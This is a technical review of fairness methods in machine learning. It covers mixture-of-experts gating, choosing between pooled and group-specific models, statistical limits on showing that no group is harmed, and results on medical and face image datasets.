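A gate can also learn to route inputs by demographic group. The network then amounts to decoupled classifiers with a less reliable group label, since the gate has to infer group membership that the patient's record may already contain. *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization* (Hwang, 2026) calls this "routing-induced bias" and attributes it to larger groups dominating the gate's training, which leads the gate to concentrate each group on a few experts.

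Hwang's method, FAMoE, has two remedies. It weights each training example by 1/n, where n is the number of examples with the same group and label. It also rewards the gate for spreading its weights, using the loss

L = L_class − λH, with H = −Σₑ πₑ ln πₑ.

H is the entropy of the weights. With four experts, it is 0 if one expert gets all the weight and 1.39 if each gets a quarter.

This penalty only indirectly discourages routing by group. A gate could give four experts weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% for men and the reverse for women. The entropy would be 1.28 for everyone, or 92% of the maximum, even though a person's sex could be determined from the weights. The weights are guaranteed to be independent of group only at maximum entropy, when they are all equal and the experts' outputs are averaged, as in one pooled model.

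Hwang tested FAMoE on celebrity photographs, with two labels to predict and two ways of grouping people. The table gives the accuracy gap between groups, averaged over people with and without the label, followed by the overall accuracy.

| Label and groups | ResNet-18 | Ordinary mixture | FAMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Attractive", by sex | 27.8 points; 79.6% | 13.3 points; 81.0% | 4.1 points; 80.0% |
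| "Attractive", by age | 16.8 points; 79.8% | 22.4 points; 81.1% | 8.3 points; 79.8% |
| "Big nose", by sex | 17.6 points; 84.0% | 16.0 points; 84.1% | 4.5 points; 80.1% |
| "Big nose", by age | 14.7 points; 84.5% | 14.1 points; 84.3% | 3.3 points; 80.8% |

The gaps shrank a lot, but reweighting accounted for nearly all of the reduction. For "attractive" by sex, reweighting cut the gap from 13.3 points to 4.2. Adding the entropy penalty reduced it only to 4.1, but raised accuracy from 79.6% to 80.0%. Reweighting works just as well with an ordinary network, and Hwang's ablation does not include one, so the experiment doesn't establish that routing caused the original gap. For "big nose", FAMoE also lowered accuracy by about 4 points, so it must have been less accurate than ResNet-18 for at least one group.

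### Should experts follow groups?

FairMoE rewards its gate for assigning inputs by group, while FAMoE is designed to prevent this. FairSMOE combines elements of both. It hides demographic attributes from the gate but trains experts to specialise in them. All three report improvements over an ordinary network or mixture, but they use different measures. Xu and colleagues look mainly for higher scores in every group, while Hwang selects models by a score that combines accuracy with the gap between groups.

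Whether experts should specialize by group depends, as with removing group information from a representation, on whether the link between group and label will persist when people use the model. Experts that specialize by age can use real differences in what a skin sign means at different ages, but they will also reproduce accidents of the dataset, such as a shortage of older women labelled "attractive".

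To test whether experts should follow population groups, a researcher could train the same network three times, with a positive, a zero and a negative weight on FairMoE's mutual-information term, keeping the number of experts and the weighting of examples fixed. The researcher would then measure each group's accuracy on ordinary test data and on data in which the group no longer predicts the label. If assigning inputs to experts by group raises accuracy on the first set and lowers it on the second, the experts have learned a shortcut.

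A less demanding check is to send each group's test images through the other group's experts. If accuracy barely changes, the experts have learned much the same rule, and separating the groups has only reduced the data available to each expert. None of the three papers reports either test, so their results cannot settle the disagreement.

### Demographic routing in language models

Hwang argues that gate weights are also useful as a visible record of how a model treats different groups, but evidence from language models suggests caution. Many large language models are mixtures of experts, and their gates respond to demographic words although nobody designed them to. In *Limited Stereotype Control Through Routing Reweighting in MoE Language Models*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) studied five such models, with 8 to 128 experts per layer. They compared neutral prompts, such as one about a doctor,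 with versions that added a word like "female". All five models routed the two kinds of prompt differently.

If the experts that respond to demographic words also carried the stereotypes, routing less input to those experts would be an easy way to reduce stereotyping. Lee and colleagues scored each expert from 0 to 1 by how strongly its use changed with demographic words. In selected layers, they then multiplied each expert's routing probability by 1 − λ × score, or by zero if that was negative, and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1.

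They measured the effect on 1,508 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair more stereotyped than the other. A model with no preference would assign a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence in half of the pairs. "Words changed" is the share of words or word pieces for which the intervention changed the set of active experts.

| Model | Words changed | Preference before | Preference after |
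|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 99.7% | 68.4% | 67.8% |
| Mixtral | 17.3% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| Qwen1.5 | 60.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3 | 99.4% | 60.5% | 59.7% |

For the fifth model, DeepSeekMoE, no intervention strength brought the preference closer to half on the tuning pairs. In the other four, no change was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Turning down experts at random had similar effects, and on Qwen3 it lowered the preference more, by 1.5 points. The models' text also showed no consistent change in toxicity or negative language.

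Lee and colleagues tuned the intervention on some of the same sentence pairs they used to evaluate it. This would normally exaggerate an effect, so the small changes are stronger evidence that the effect is weak. One intervention lowered OLMoE's preference by 6.1 points, but it shut down 58 of the 64 experts in a layer and made the model much worse at predicting text.

The experiment changed routing only after training and applied the same adjustment to every word, so gates trained for fairness, as in FairMoE or FAMoE, might still give better control. The experiment does show that a gate can respond strongly to a group even when the experts it selects don't hold what the model has learned about that group. Gate weights broken down by sex or race are therefore weak evidence that a network has demographic experts or that it treats the groups alike.

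## Choosing between the expert and the pooled model for each group

After training a pooled model and an expert for each group, a designer has to choose which one each group should use. FairSDE bases this choice on held-out validation data. Tan and colleagues give two rules, one to raise worst-group performance and one to narrow the performance gap.

The first method, called the greedy strategy, compares the expert and pooled models on each group's validation data and picks the one with the higher score.

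The second is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let vₐ be 1 if group a gets its expert and 0 if it keeps the pooled model. The group's score is then

αₐ = vₐ αₐ(expert) + (1 − vₐ) αₐ(pooled).

The program chooses the values of vₐ that minimise

Δ − λ Σₐ pₐαₐ, with αₐ ≥ αₐ(pooled) for every group,

where Δ is the performance gap, pₐ is group a's share of the population, and λ sets the importance of the average score. The constraint is the no-harm condition. The program always has a solution, because giving everyone the pooled model satisfies the constraint. With two groups there are only four combinations to compare.

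The program's constraint and the greedy rule both reject any expert that scores below the pooled model, so the two methods can differ only on experts that score higher. The greedy rule accepts all of these, which gives the highest possible average and worst-group scores on the validation data. The program can get a smaller gap only by keeping the pooled model for some group whose expert scores higher.

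### When the program withholds an improvement

Suppose group a is already the best served, and its expert scores higher than the pooled model by g. Adopting the expert widens the gap by g and raises the average score by pₐg. The objective changes by

g − λpₐg = g(1 − λpₐ).

The program minimises its objective, so it adopts the best-served group's expert only if λpₐ is greater than 1, where pₐ is that group's share of the population. The size of the improvement makes no difference. If the group is half of the population, λ must be above 2, and if it is 5%, λ must be above 20. For the other groups, any positive λ is enough, as long as their experts don't lift them above the best-served group.

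The table shows test AUCs from three trials on glaucoma scans, with the two sexes as the groups. The models were retrained for each trial, and the choices under both rules were based on validation data.

| Trial | Group 1: pooled / expert | Group 2: pooled / expert | Greedy rule | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.19 / 81.45 | 83.80 / 83.66 | Both experts; gap 2.21 | Expert for group 1 only; gap 2.35 |
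| 2 | 79.98 / 80.38 | 82.90 / 83.83 | Expert for group 2 only; gap 3.85 | No experts; gap 2.92 |
| 3 | 80.45 / 82.17 | 82.02 / 83.13 | Both experts; gap 0.95 | Expert for group 1 only; gap 0.15 |

In trial 3, the program left group 2 at 82.02, although its expert scored 83.13. The gap between the groups was therefore 0.15 points; it would have been 0.95 if both had used their experts.

The threshold for λpₐ is below 1 in this trial because group 1's expert had already raised group 1's score just above group 2's. Group 2's expert would raise group 2's score by 1.11 points, turning a deficit of 0.15 into a lead of 0.96, so the gap would grow by 0.81. If the validation scores had been the same as these test scores, the program would not have selected the expert whenever λpₐ was below about 0.73, which means a λ below about 1.5 for a group that makes up half of the patients.

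### Should a designer withhold a gain?

Dwork and colleagues had considered this problem in 2017. They let a designer combine accuracy and differences between groups in one "joint loss". They call a joint loss monotonic if extra errors in a group can never reduce it, as long as the number of positive predictions in each group stays the same. For two groups with error rates ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, one such loss is

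(1 − w)(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) + w|ℓ₁ − ℓ₂| = 2w max(ℓ₁, ℓ₂) + (1 − 2w)(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂).

If w is ½, only the worse-served group's error counts. If w is greater than ½, the total error has a negative weight, so the loss falls when the better-served group gets more wrong predictions. The loss is therefore monotonic only if w is at most ½.

FairSDE's objective has the same form. When the scores are accuracies and the two groups are the same size, it equals |ℓ₁ − ℓ₂| + (λ/2)(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂), apart from a constant. It is monotonic only if λ is at least 2, which matches the threshold for a group that makes up half of the population. With a smaller λ, more errors in the better-served group improve the objective. The no-harm constraint limits this effect, since the program can leave a group unimproved but cannot make it do worse than under the pooled model.

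Dwork and colleagues illustrate the danger with a teacher who plans a semester's lessons to close the gap between two groups of students. If no curriculum can bring the lower-performing group up to the other's level in that time, a teacher who puts enough weight on the gap has reason to deliberately teach the higher-performing group badly. They conclude that a gap can be a good measure of unfairness but a bad objective to minimise.

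Monotonicity also makes training easier. With a monotonic loss, the best combination gives each group a classifier that makes the fewest errors of any with the same number of positive predictions. A designer can find this combination by training classifiers on each group separately and then comparing combinations of them. A non-monotonic loss may be lowest for a less accurate classifier that ordinary training would never produce. Penalties on differences in the number of positive predictions are monotonic, but a penalty on differences in false-negative rates is not.

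The main argument against withholding a gain is that doing so helps nobody in a case like trial 3. Group 1's AUC is 82.17 whichever model group 2 uses, so withholding group 2's expert makes diagnosis less accurate for half of the patients without improving it for the rest. Tan and colleagues defend withholding it because improving the better-served group could cause unfairness.

Dwork and colleagues accept that a non-monotonic loss may be desirable where equal error rates are the primary requirement and people would prefer a lottery to any inequity. Withholding a gain is also easier to justify if the groups compete for a limited resource. If a clinic uses the scores to allocate 100 specialist appointments, finding more of the sick patients in one group can leave fewer appointments for the other. But if each patient's treatment depends only on their own result, the greedy rule better fits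 the principle of doing the best one can for each patient.

### How often validation data pick the wrong model

In trial 2, the pooled model scored higher than group 1's expert on the validation data, so both rules kept the pooled model for that group. On the test data, though, the expert's AUC was 0.40 points higher. The greedy rule gave an expert only to the group that was already better served, and the gap rose from 2.92 to 3.85 points.

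In trial 1, the greedy rule made the opposite error by adopting group 2's expert, which was 0.14 points worse than the pooled model on the test data. This broke the no-harm condition the rule was meant to enforce. The program avoided this loss, probably because it was withholding the expert from the better-served group anyway. Over the three trials, the greedy rule's worst-group AUC averaged 81.20%, compared with 81.33% for always using both experts.

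Such errors are unsurprising, because the validation set had only 300 patients, or about 150 of each sex. If half of each sex had glaucoma, an AUC of 81% would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. Comparing two models on the same patients cancels much of this error, but probably not enough to detect a difference of 0.4 points.

The calculation is simpler for accuracy. Suppose only the expert is right for 5.5% of a group, and only the pooled model is right for 4.5%. Exactly one model is then right in 10% of cases, and the expert is 1 percentage point more accurate. Among 100 validation cases, the expert will get one more right on average, but the standard deviation of this difference is about 3.2. The table shows how often the expert will score higher, with ties broken at random, and how often a two-sided test at the 5% level will find it significantly better.

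| Validation cases from the group | Better model scores higher | Test detects the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 5% |
| 500 | 76% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 17% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 61% |
| 7,800 | over 99% | 80% |

The number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detection is approximately

n = 7.85 × (share of cases on which the models disagree in correctness) / (gain)².

Halving the gain therefore quadruples the number of cases needed. A gain of 5 points requires only about 310 cases, and even with 100 cases, the better model will score higher about 95% of the time.

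By the same figures, the greedy rule with 100 validation cases will adopt an expert that is 1 point worse than the pooled model 38% of the time. If six groups all have such experts, it will harm at least one group 94% of the time. Each mistake lowers accuracy only slightly, and the rule is much better at avoiding large harms. But showing that a method harms no group, even by 1 point, takes far more data than a typical medical dataset contains.

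### Trees of groups

FairSDE takes the groups as given. Ustun and colleagues also choose which groups should have their own classifier. With sex and age as attributes, their method might train one classifier for young men, one for older men and one for all women. This arrangement is a tree that splits people by sex and then splits only the men by age.

They want each tree to satisfy rationality, their name for the no-harm condition, and envy-freeness, meaning that no group would do better with another group's classifier. If envy-freeness fails, people in some group could expect better predictions by lying about their age or sex. Both conditions apply to the smallest groups that the attributes define, even when several of those groups share a classifier. Otherwise, a classifier for all women could meet the conditions by helping women on average while harming older women.

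The method grows the tree as follows.

1. Start with the pooled classifier for everyone.
2. For each current group, consider splitting it by each attribute not yet used there, provided that the resulting groups have enough data.
3. Train a classifier on each part.
4. Keep the split with the lowest bound on the chance that some group's classifier violates a condition.
5. Repeat until no splits remain, saving the tree at each step.

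The bound in step 4 is a sum of terms of the form 4 exp(−n g²/2), where n is the number of training examples in a group and g is its classifier's advantage over an alternative on those examples. With an advantage of 10 percentage points, the term is 0.33 for a group of 500 and 2.4 for a group of 100. A value above 1 puts no limit on the actual probability, but the procedure can still use it to rank splits.

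A theorem gives the amount of data needed to guarantee both conditions with probability 1 − δ. Each group needs at least

n = [64 ln|H| + 4 ln(2|Z|²/δ)] / ε²

training examples, where |H| is the number of classifiers in the family, |Z| is the number of groups, and ε is the group's smallest advantage over any alternative on the training data. For a million classifiers, four groups, an advantage of 10 points and δ = 5%, this is about 91,000 people per group. The largest dataset in their experiments had about 63,000 people in total. The theorem therefore couldn't have certified such an advantage for these groups, and the method relies on a further test with held-out data.

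### Pruning and the burden of proof

The test, an exact McNemar test, discards any saved trees that appear to violate a condition. It uses only the people for whom one classifier is right and the other wrong. If the two classifiers are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be the wrong one, as in a series of fair coin flips.

For example, suppose that in 10 of a group's 100 held-out cases, either the expert or the pooled model is wrong, but not both. If the expert is wrong in 7 of those 10, it has made four more errors than the pooled model. But a fair coin tossed 10 times has a 17% chance of landing heads 7 or more times, so the test doesn't reject the expert at the 10% significance level.

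The procedure also corrects for running many tests. Comparing six classifiers on six groups takes 36 tests, so each must meet a significance level of 0.28%. The procedure would then keep the expert in the example unless the expert was wrong in all 10 disagreements, which would make it 10 points less accurate than the pooled model on these cases.

Ustun and colleagues call this an optimistic approach because they assume that an expert is harmless until the data show otherwise. They justify it on the grounds that their classifiers already meet both conditions on the training data. But choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors for each group guarantees this, so it is weak evidence about new patients. They also mention the reverse approach of keeping the pooled model unless there is enough evidence for a separate one.

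The choice of rule makes a big difference. The next table compares three rules for 1,000 validation cases when one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of them. The significance tests are one-sided, at the 10% level, with no correction for multiple tests.

| Rule | Adopts an expert that is 1 point better | Adopts an expert that is 1 point worse |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt unless significantly worse | 99% | 61% |
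| Adopt if it scores higher | 84% | 16% |
| Adopt only if significantly better | 39% | 1% |

If gains and losses matter equally and are equally likely, the middle rule is best. Losses matter more than gains under the no-harm condition, which favours the last rule, even though that rule would leave many groups without a useful expert.

Ustun and colleagues tested their trees on five datasets, using linear classifiers that minimise the number of training errors. The table shows the results on test data. The largest gain is the biggest increase in accuracy for any group compared with the pooled classifier.

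| Dataset | Groups | Classifiers | Largest gain | Change in performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult incomes | 12 | 9 | 10.0 points | +1.9 points |
| Sleep apnea | 6 | 2 | 30.8 points | −6.8 points |
| Rearrest | 6 | 2 | 2.2 points | −2.6 points |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 4 | 2.8 points | +0.8 points |
| Rearrest for a violent crime | 6 | 6 | 14.4 points | −8.4 points |

The researchers found no significant violations of either condition. A separate logistic regression for every group produced five violations across three of the datasets. The trees often used fewer classifiers than there were groups, so a good division doesn't have to give every group its own expert. However, the researchers counted violations with the same kind of test, which would have missed small harms in small groups. The gap also widened on two datasets, which their conditions allow.

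### Improving one group at a time

A tree assigns each person to one branch, but groups such as women and people over 60 overlap. Another approach is to start with the pooled model and build a list of rules, one group at a time. When someone finds a model that beats the current predictions for a group, the designer adds a rule at the top of the list that applies the new model to members of that group and passes everyone else to the next rule.

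If each change must lower the group's error rate by at least ε, and the group makes up at least a share p of the population, each change lowers the overall error rate by at least pε, so there can be at most 1/(pε) changes. For groups of at least 10% of the population and improvements of at least 2 percentage points, the limit is 500 changes.

When groups overlap, adding a rule for one can harm another. Suppose women already have a good expert and the designer adds a rule for everyone over 60. The new model may help older people overall but be worse for older women, which raises the error rate for women as a group. The designer therefore has to recheck earlier groups after each change. If women have lost accuracy, the designer can return them to the earlier version of the list. This repair also lowers the overall error rate, so the process still ends.

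In a "bias bounty", outsiders look for a group that the model performs badly on and submit a better model for it, so the designer doesn't have to think of all the groups in advance. The designer must then check the submissions on data that nobody has used to develop them. If 100 submissions are no better than the current model, about 5 will pass a one-sided test at the 5% level by luck. Repeated checks on the same data make this worse, because people can adjust their submissions to fit that data.

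Suriyakumar and colleagues propose a simpler fix that can be applied one group at a time. They train a group-blind model, a model that takes group attributes as inputs, and a separate model for each group. Any group harmed by the model that takes group attributes can use whichever of the three works best for it.

### Harm in clinical models

Their study also shows why these checks are needed even when a model improves on average. They trained logistic regressions to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnea, first without group attributes and then with sex and age band as inputs. The table gives the error rates on the training data.

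| Group | People | Group-blind model | With sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

The group inputs lowered the overall error rate by 1 point but raised it for men under 30 and women over 60. The increases could easily be due to chance, since they come from about one extra error among the men and three among the women, but Suriyakumar and colleagues report similar effects on test data.

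A small invented example gives a reason to expect such harm. All 25 young men and 25 older women have a disease, while none of the 24 young women or 27 older men do. A group-blind model with no other features predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 errors. A linear model with sex and age as inputs can add one adjustment for being young and another for being female, but it can't treat young women as an exception. It makes the fewest errors when it predicts disease for everyone except older men. All 24 of those errors are among the young women, for whom the group-blind model made none.

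Suriyakumar and colleagues then looked for harm on six clinical datasets. They compared logistic regressions, random forests and neural networks, using either group inputs or separate models. The most common design was a logistic regression with a separate input for each attribute. Under this design, at least one group had a significant violation of rationality or envy-freeness on four of the six datasets when they measured error rates, and on five when they measured AUC or calibration.

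No design avoided harm in every case. On one set of 7,797 intensive-care records, separate logistic regressions slightly lowered the overall error rate but raised the error rate for HIV-positive patients over 30 by 10%. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that checking for harm is the most reliable way to avoid it.

The exact number of violations is less certain. For sleep apnea, their results list six gains and four violations of rationality among six groups, which is impossible if each group counts once. They also state the null hypothesis of their test in two contradictory ways. The groups' own error rates show that some groups lose accuracy while the average improves, so that finding doesn't depend on these counts.

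In a case study of 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, adding sex and race as inputs to a model that predicted death lowered the overall error rate by 1.4 points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men in the "other" racial category. Men in the "other" category would have had an error rate 5.6 points lower if they had reported a different race. Using the model without sex and race for both groups removed the harm.

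Separate models did even better, with error rates 15.6 points lower than the group-blind model's for Black men and more than 30 points lower for Black women. But the test used only a fifth of the data, or about 413 patients across all six groups. If the researchers used the same patients to choose each group's best model and to measure its gain, the gains are also likely to be too high, because this favours models that did well on those patients by chance.

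### Limits on checking every group

The more groups a model serves, the harder it is to verify that it harms none of them. Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues, in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* (2022), measure the "benefit of personalization", the smallest gain that any group gets from a model that uses group attributes:

γ = min over a of [Rₐ(group-blind) − Rₐ(personalized)].

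A negative value means that the model harms at least one group. In one example, a logistic regression that used sex, race and immigration status to predict incomes raised overall accuracy by 0.2 points on held-out data but lowered accuracy in six of the eight groups, by up to 2.8 points.

They ask how well any test could distinguish a model that harms some group from one that improves every group by at least ε. With d groups and m people in each, they find that in the worst case the test's probability of error is at least

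1 − (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2) / √d.

One of their examples uses data on 8 billion people, roughly the world's population, and a gain of 1 point. The bound is 13% with 18 yes-or-no attributes and 97% with 19, which create 524,288 groups of about 15,000 people each. For a dataset of 50,000 people, they put the limit at three attributes.

The 97% can't be the average of the false-alarm and missed-harm rates, as the paper defines it, because deciding by coin toss gives an average of 50%. The figure makes sense as the sum of the two rates, which gives an average of about 48%. The conclusion for 19 attributes still holds, because a test with that average error is nearly useless. For 50,000 people and four attributes, however, the same correction lowers the bound from 53% to 27%, so three attributes is not a sharp limit.

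Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, derive a more general bound that never exceeds 50%. It also covers groups of different sizes and continuous outcomes. For a classifier with k yes-or-no attributes and equal groups, getting the bound down to an error probability of v requires at least

m = ln[1 + 4 × 2ᵏ(1 − 2v)²] / ln(1 + ε²)

people per group. With one attribute, a gain of 1 point and an error probability of 25%, this is about 11,000 people in each group. With only 100 people in total, the bound is above 40%.

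The formula corresponds to a very unfavourable case, in which exactly one of the two models is right about each person. If that is true for only 10% of people, as in the earlier example, the same reasoning gives about 1,100 people per group. This is a minimum for a test that is wrong a quarter of the time, so it is consistent with the estimate of 7,800 for a much more reliable test.

Cornelis and colleagues applied their bound to neural networks that predicted whether intensive-care patients would stay for more than three days. The table shows how accuracy changed when they added age and race as inputs.

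| Group | Test patients | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | +0.63 points |
| White, 18 to 45 | 1,146 | +0.44 points |
| Non-White, over 45 | 3,052 | −0.26 points |
| Non-White, 18 to 45 | 696 | −2.16 points |
| Everyone | 13,337 | +0.26 points |

They set ε at 0.2 points and found that any test would have an error probability of at least 40% in the worst case. They conclude that these data can't show whether the added attributes help or harm every group, and that a designer would probably keep the group-blind model.

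This is partly because ε is so small. The loss for younger non-White patients was about ten times as large. If exactly one of the two models was correct for 10% of these patients, that loss would be about 1.8 standard errors from zero, which is suggestive evidence of harm. A designer who decides in advance what size of loss would matter to patients, such as 2 or 3 points, can therefore run a much more informative test than one who tries to rule out every loss.

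Continuous outcomes can also make testing easier. When Cornelis and colleagues predicted length of stay in days, the lower bound on the error probability fell below 5% for the same ε, measured in units of squared error. Predictions were more accurate for all four groups when age and race were included, and the test supported a gain for every group. Unlike a yes-or-no prediction, a prediction in days shows how far off the model was, so each patient can provide more information about which model is better.

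## Results on medical and face images

Tan and colleagues tested FairSDE on three medical datasets and two sets of face photographs.

| Dataset | Images | What the network predicts | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | About 10,000 skin lesions | Malignant or benign | Sex; age, split at 60 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 51,450 chest X-rays | Whether the X-ray is free of findings | Sex; White or non-White |
| Harvard-GF | 3,300 eye scans | Glaucoma | Sex; Asian, Black or White |
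| CelebA | Over 200,000 celebrity photographs | Straight hair; smiling | Sex |
| UTKFace | Over 20,000 faces | Sex, with race as the group; White or non-White, with sex as the group | Race; sex |

In ten comparisons, the researchers tested FairSDE against the ordinary pooled model, separate heads on the pooled model's representations, and six fairness methods. They trained ResNet-18 from scratch three times for each method.

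Some of the tasks differ greatly from clinical practice. The skin lesions labeled "benign" include basal cell carcinoma, a cancer, and a classifier that labels faces as White or non-White has little obvious use.

### Gains over the pooled model

The next table gives worst-group performance, with the standard deviation over the three runs. The medical scores are AUCs and the face scores are accuracies.

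| Task and groups | Pooled model | Separate heads | FairSDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, by sex | 82.78 ± 0.26 | 82.20 ± 0.32 | 83.48 ± 0.18 |
| Skin lesions, by age | 75.13 ± 0.14 | 73.73 ± 0.08 | 76.03 ± 0.20 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 81.53 ± 0.07 | 81.62 ± 0.14 | 81.92 ± 0.32 |
| Chest X-rays, by race | 81.70 ± 0.26 | 81.89 ± 0.17 | 82.17 ± 0.14 |
| Glaucoma, by sex | 80.54 ± 0.50 | 84.21 ± 0.52 | 81.20 ± 0.91 |
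| Glaucoma, by race | 78.13 ± 0.80 | 80.44 ± 1.09 | 78.61 ± 1.05 |
| CelebA hair, by sex | 77.60 ± 0.09 | 77.70 | 79.16 ± 0.05 |
| CelebA smiling, by sex | 90.68 ± 0.04 | 90.58 ± 0.17 | 91.21 ± 0.15 |
| UTKFace, by sex | 76.52 ± 0.74 | 72.58 ± 1.13 | 79.52 ± 0.70 |
| UTKFace, by race | 80.04 ± 0.63 | 80.52 ± 0.52 | 82.75 ± 0.19 |

FairSDE beat the pooled model in all ten comparisons, and in eight it had the highest worst-group score of any method. Its gains were 0.4 to 0.9 points on the medical images and 0.5 to 3.0 points on the face images.

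On the skin lesion images, the performance gap between age groups fell by about a fifteenth, from 13.05 points to 12.17. It narrowed almost entirely because performance improved for the worse-served group, while the other group's AUC stayed at about 88.2%.

FairSDE's largest gain was on UTKFace with sex as the group, where the gap also narrowed from 3.29 to 1.98 points. FSCL+, which removes group information from the representation, achieved 70% of FairSDE's worst-group gain on this task and 75% with race as the group. The two methods treat group information in opposite ways, but both bring the representations of images with the same label closer together. This fits the ablation results, in which class separation seemed to matter more than group separation.

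For glaucoma by race, the gain of 0.48 points is well within the noise, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.76 points with three runs per method. The pooled models also give an indication of the noise, because they don't use the group attribute and so should have the same overall AUC in the sex and race comparisons. Their overall AUC was 81.60% in one set of runs and 82.59% in the other, a difference of 0.99 points, which is larger than FairSDE's gain in overall AUC in either comparison.

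The standard deviations also understate the uncertainty because they mainly reflect differences between training runs. The glaucoma test set has 900 patients, or about 300 of each race. If half of each group has the disease, an AUC of 78% for that group has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Even with both models tested on the same patients, a new sample could change the size of a half-point gain or reverse it.

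### Separate heads on balanced and unbalanced data

On the glaucoma scans, the simpler method, separate heads, was clearly better than FairSDE. In the comparison by sex, separate heads reached an overall AUC of 84.44%, against 82.31% for FairSDE, and the gap between the sexes was 0.42 points, against 1.81. In the comparison by race, they reached 84.81%, against 82.83%. The racial gap was wider with separate heads, at 7.17 points against 6.12, but the worst-served group still did better than with FairSDE.

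On the skin lesion images, separate heads did worse than the pooled model for both sex and age. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference from the Harvard-GF results to group balance. Harvard-GF has equal numbers of Asian, Black and White patients and nearly equal numbers of men and women, while they describe the other datasets as less balanced.

Balanced group sizes probably help, since models overfit small groups more easily, but sample size alone cannot explain the results. The glaucoma training set has only 2,100 scans, so each racial group's head was trained on about 700, yet these heads did well.

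Balance between groups also cannot fully explain when separate heads help. HAM10000 and UTKFace both have roughly similar numbers of men and women, but separate heads lowered AUC for the worse-served sex by 0.6 points on HAM10000's skin lesions and accuracy by 3.9 points on UTKFace. The datasets also differ in their images, tasks and label frequencies, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of balance. A better test would be to remove most of one group's scans from the glaucoma training data in stages and check when separate heads stop helping.

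It is also unclear whether the heads helped because they were separate. Retraining the last layer can improve a network even when all groups share that layer. Tan and colleagues did not report results for a single retrained head. If such a head had also reached an AUC of about 84%, the gain would have nothing to do with demographic groups.

On the CelebA hair task, separate heads had an overall accuracy of 81.40%, close to the pooled model's 81.28%. An appendix table gives 91.14% instead, but that row is identical to another method's results on the smiling task, so it appears to be a copying error.

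Given these results, adding separate heads as a third candidate in FairSDE's selection step would probably have raised the glaucoma scores, and it would take little extra work.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

FairSDE uses each person's group at prediction time, while the pooled baseline does not. Part of FairSDE's advantage could therefore come from the extra information. A pooled model with the group as an input would allow a more equal comparison, but it would not necessarily have smaller gaps between groups. *Exploring Positive-Sum Fairness in Medical AI* compared four image networks and found that adding race as an input improved overall performance but widened the gaps between groups.

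The fallback to the pooled model also makes FairSDE unlikely to do much worse than that model. "No harm" in the results table is therefore partly due to the design, and it is weaker evidence for the experts themselves than ten wins might suggest.

Selection can produce a gain even when the experts are no better than the pooled model. For example, a designer could train two pooled models that differ only in their random starting weights, and give each group the one that works better for it. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, perfect selection raises a group's expected score by σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. With the spread of 0.80 points seen for glaucoma by race, the gain would be 0.45 points, almost all of FairSDE's gain. Real selection is less accurate, so the effect would be smaller, but choosing between two pooled models would be a useful control.

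ResNet-18 is a small network by current standards, and Tan and colleagues did not pretrain it. A stronger encoder might already keep the details that the experts recover, or it might give the experts better features. The choice of network can affect group differences. In *An investigation into the impact of deep learning model choice*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2023) trained four networks to outline the heart on MRI scans. They found racial bias in all four and sex bias in three, but the severity of the bias varied between networks.

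Most of the groups are also very broad. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) measured the accuracy gap between skin-tone groups for three networks, first with patients divided into three groups and then into six. The finer division widened the gap from 8.1 to 11.2 points, from 5.1 to 11.5, and from 6.7 to 10.3. Some widening is expected by chance, because smaller groups have noisier scores and there are more of them to compare. Still, a two-way split by age or race can hide patients for whom both the expert and the pooled model work badly.

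The training, validation and test images for each task come from the same dataset. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their selection step may fail if patients at a new hospital differ from those in the validation data.

### Heart scans: separate models and balanced batches

*MEDFAIR* (2023) is a benchmark for comparing fairness methods across medical imaging datasets. It found widespread bias, and none of the methods it tested could prevent it, according to a summary in *How Bias in Medical AI Affects Diagnoses Across Different Groups*. *MEDFAIR* also noted that researchers had not agreed on one measure of fairness for medical images. A study of heart scans shows how much the choice of measure can matter.

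Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Cardiac MR Image Analysis*, trained networks to outline the chambers and muscle of the heart on MRI scans of 5,903 people, about 80% of them White. They compared an ordinary pooled model with several alternatives:

- **Balanced batches.** One pooled model sees equal numbers of people from each racial group in every training batch.
- **Separate models.** A network trains on everybody for 500 rounds, and a copy for each group then trains for another 500 on that group's scans alone.
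- **A balanced dataset.** One model trains on an equal, small number of people from each group.

The table gives Dice scores as percentages. The White scores in the last three rows follow from the published averages.

| Model | Black | Asian | Mixed race | White | Average of six groups | Standard deviation between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled model | 85.9 | 88.9 | 84.5 | 93.5 | 87.7 | 3.25 |
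| Balanced batches | 93.1 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 90.9 | 93.2 | 1.22 |
| Separate models | 92.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 91.1 | 92.6 | 0.89 |
| Balanced dataset | 79.8 | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.3 | 80.3 | 0.65 |

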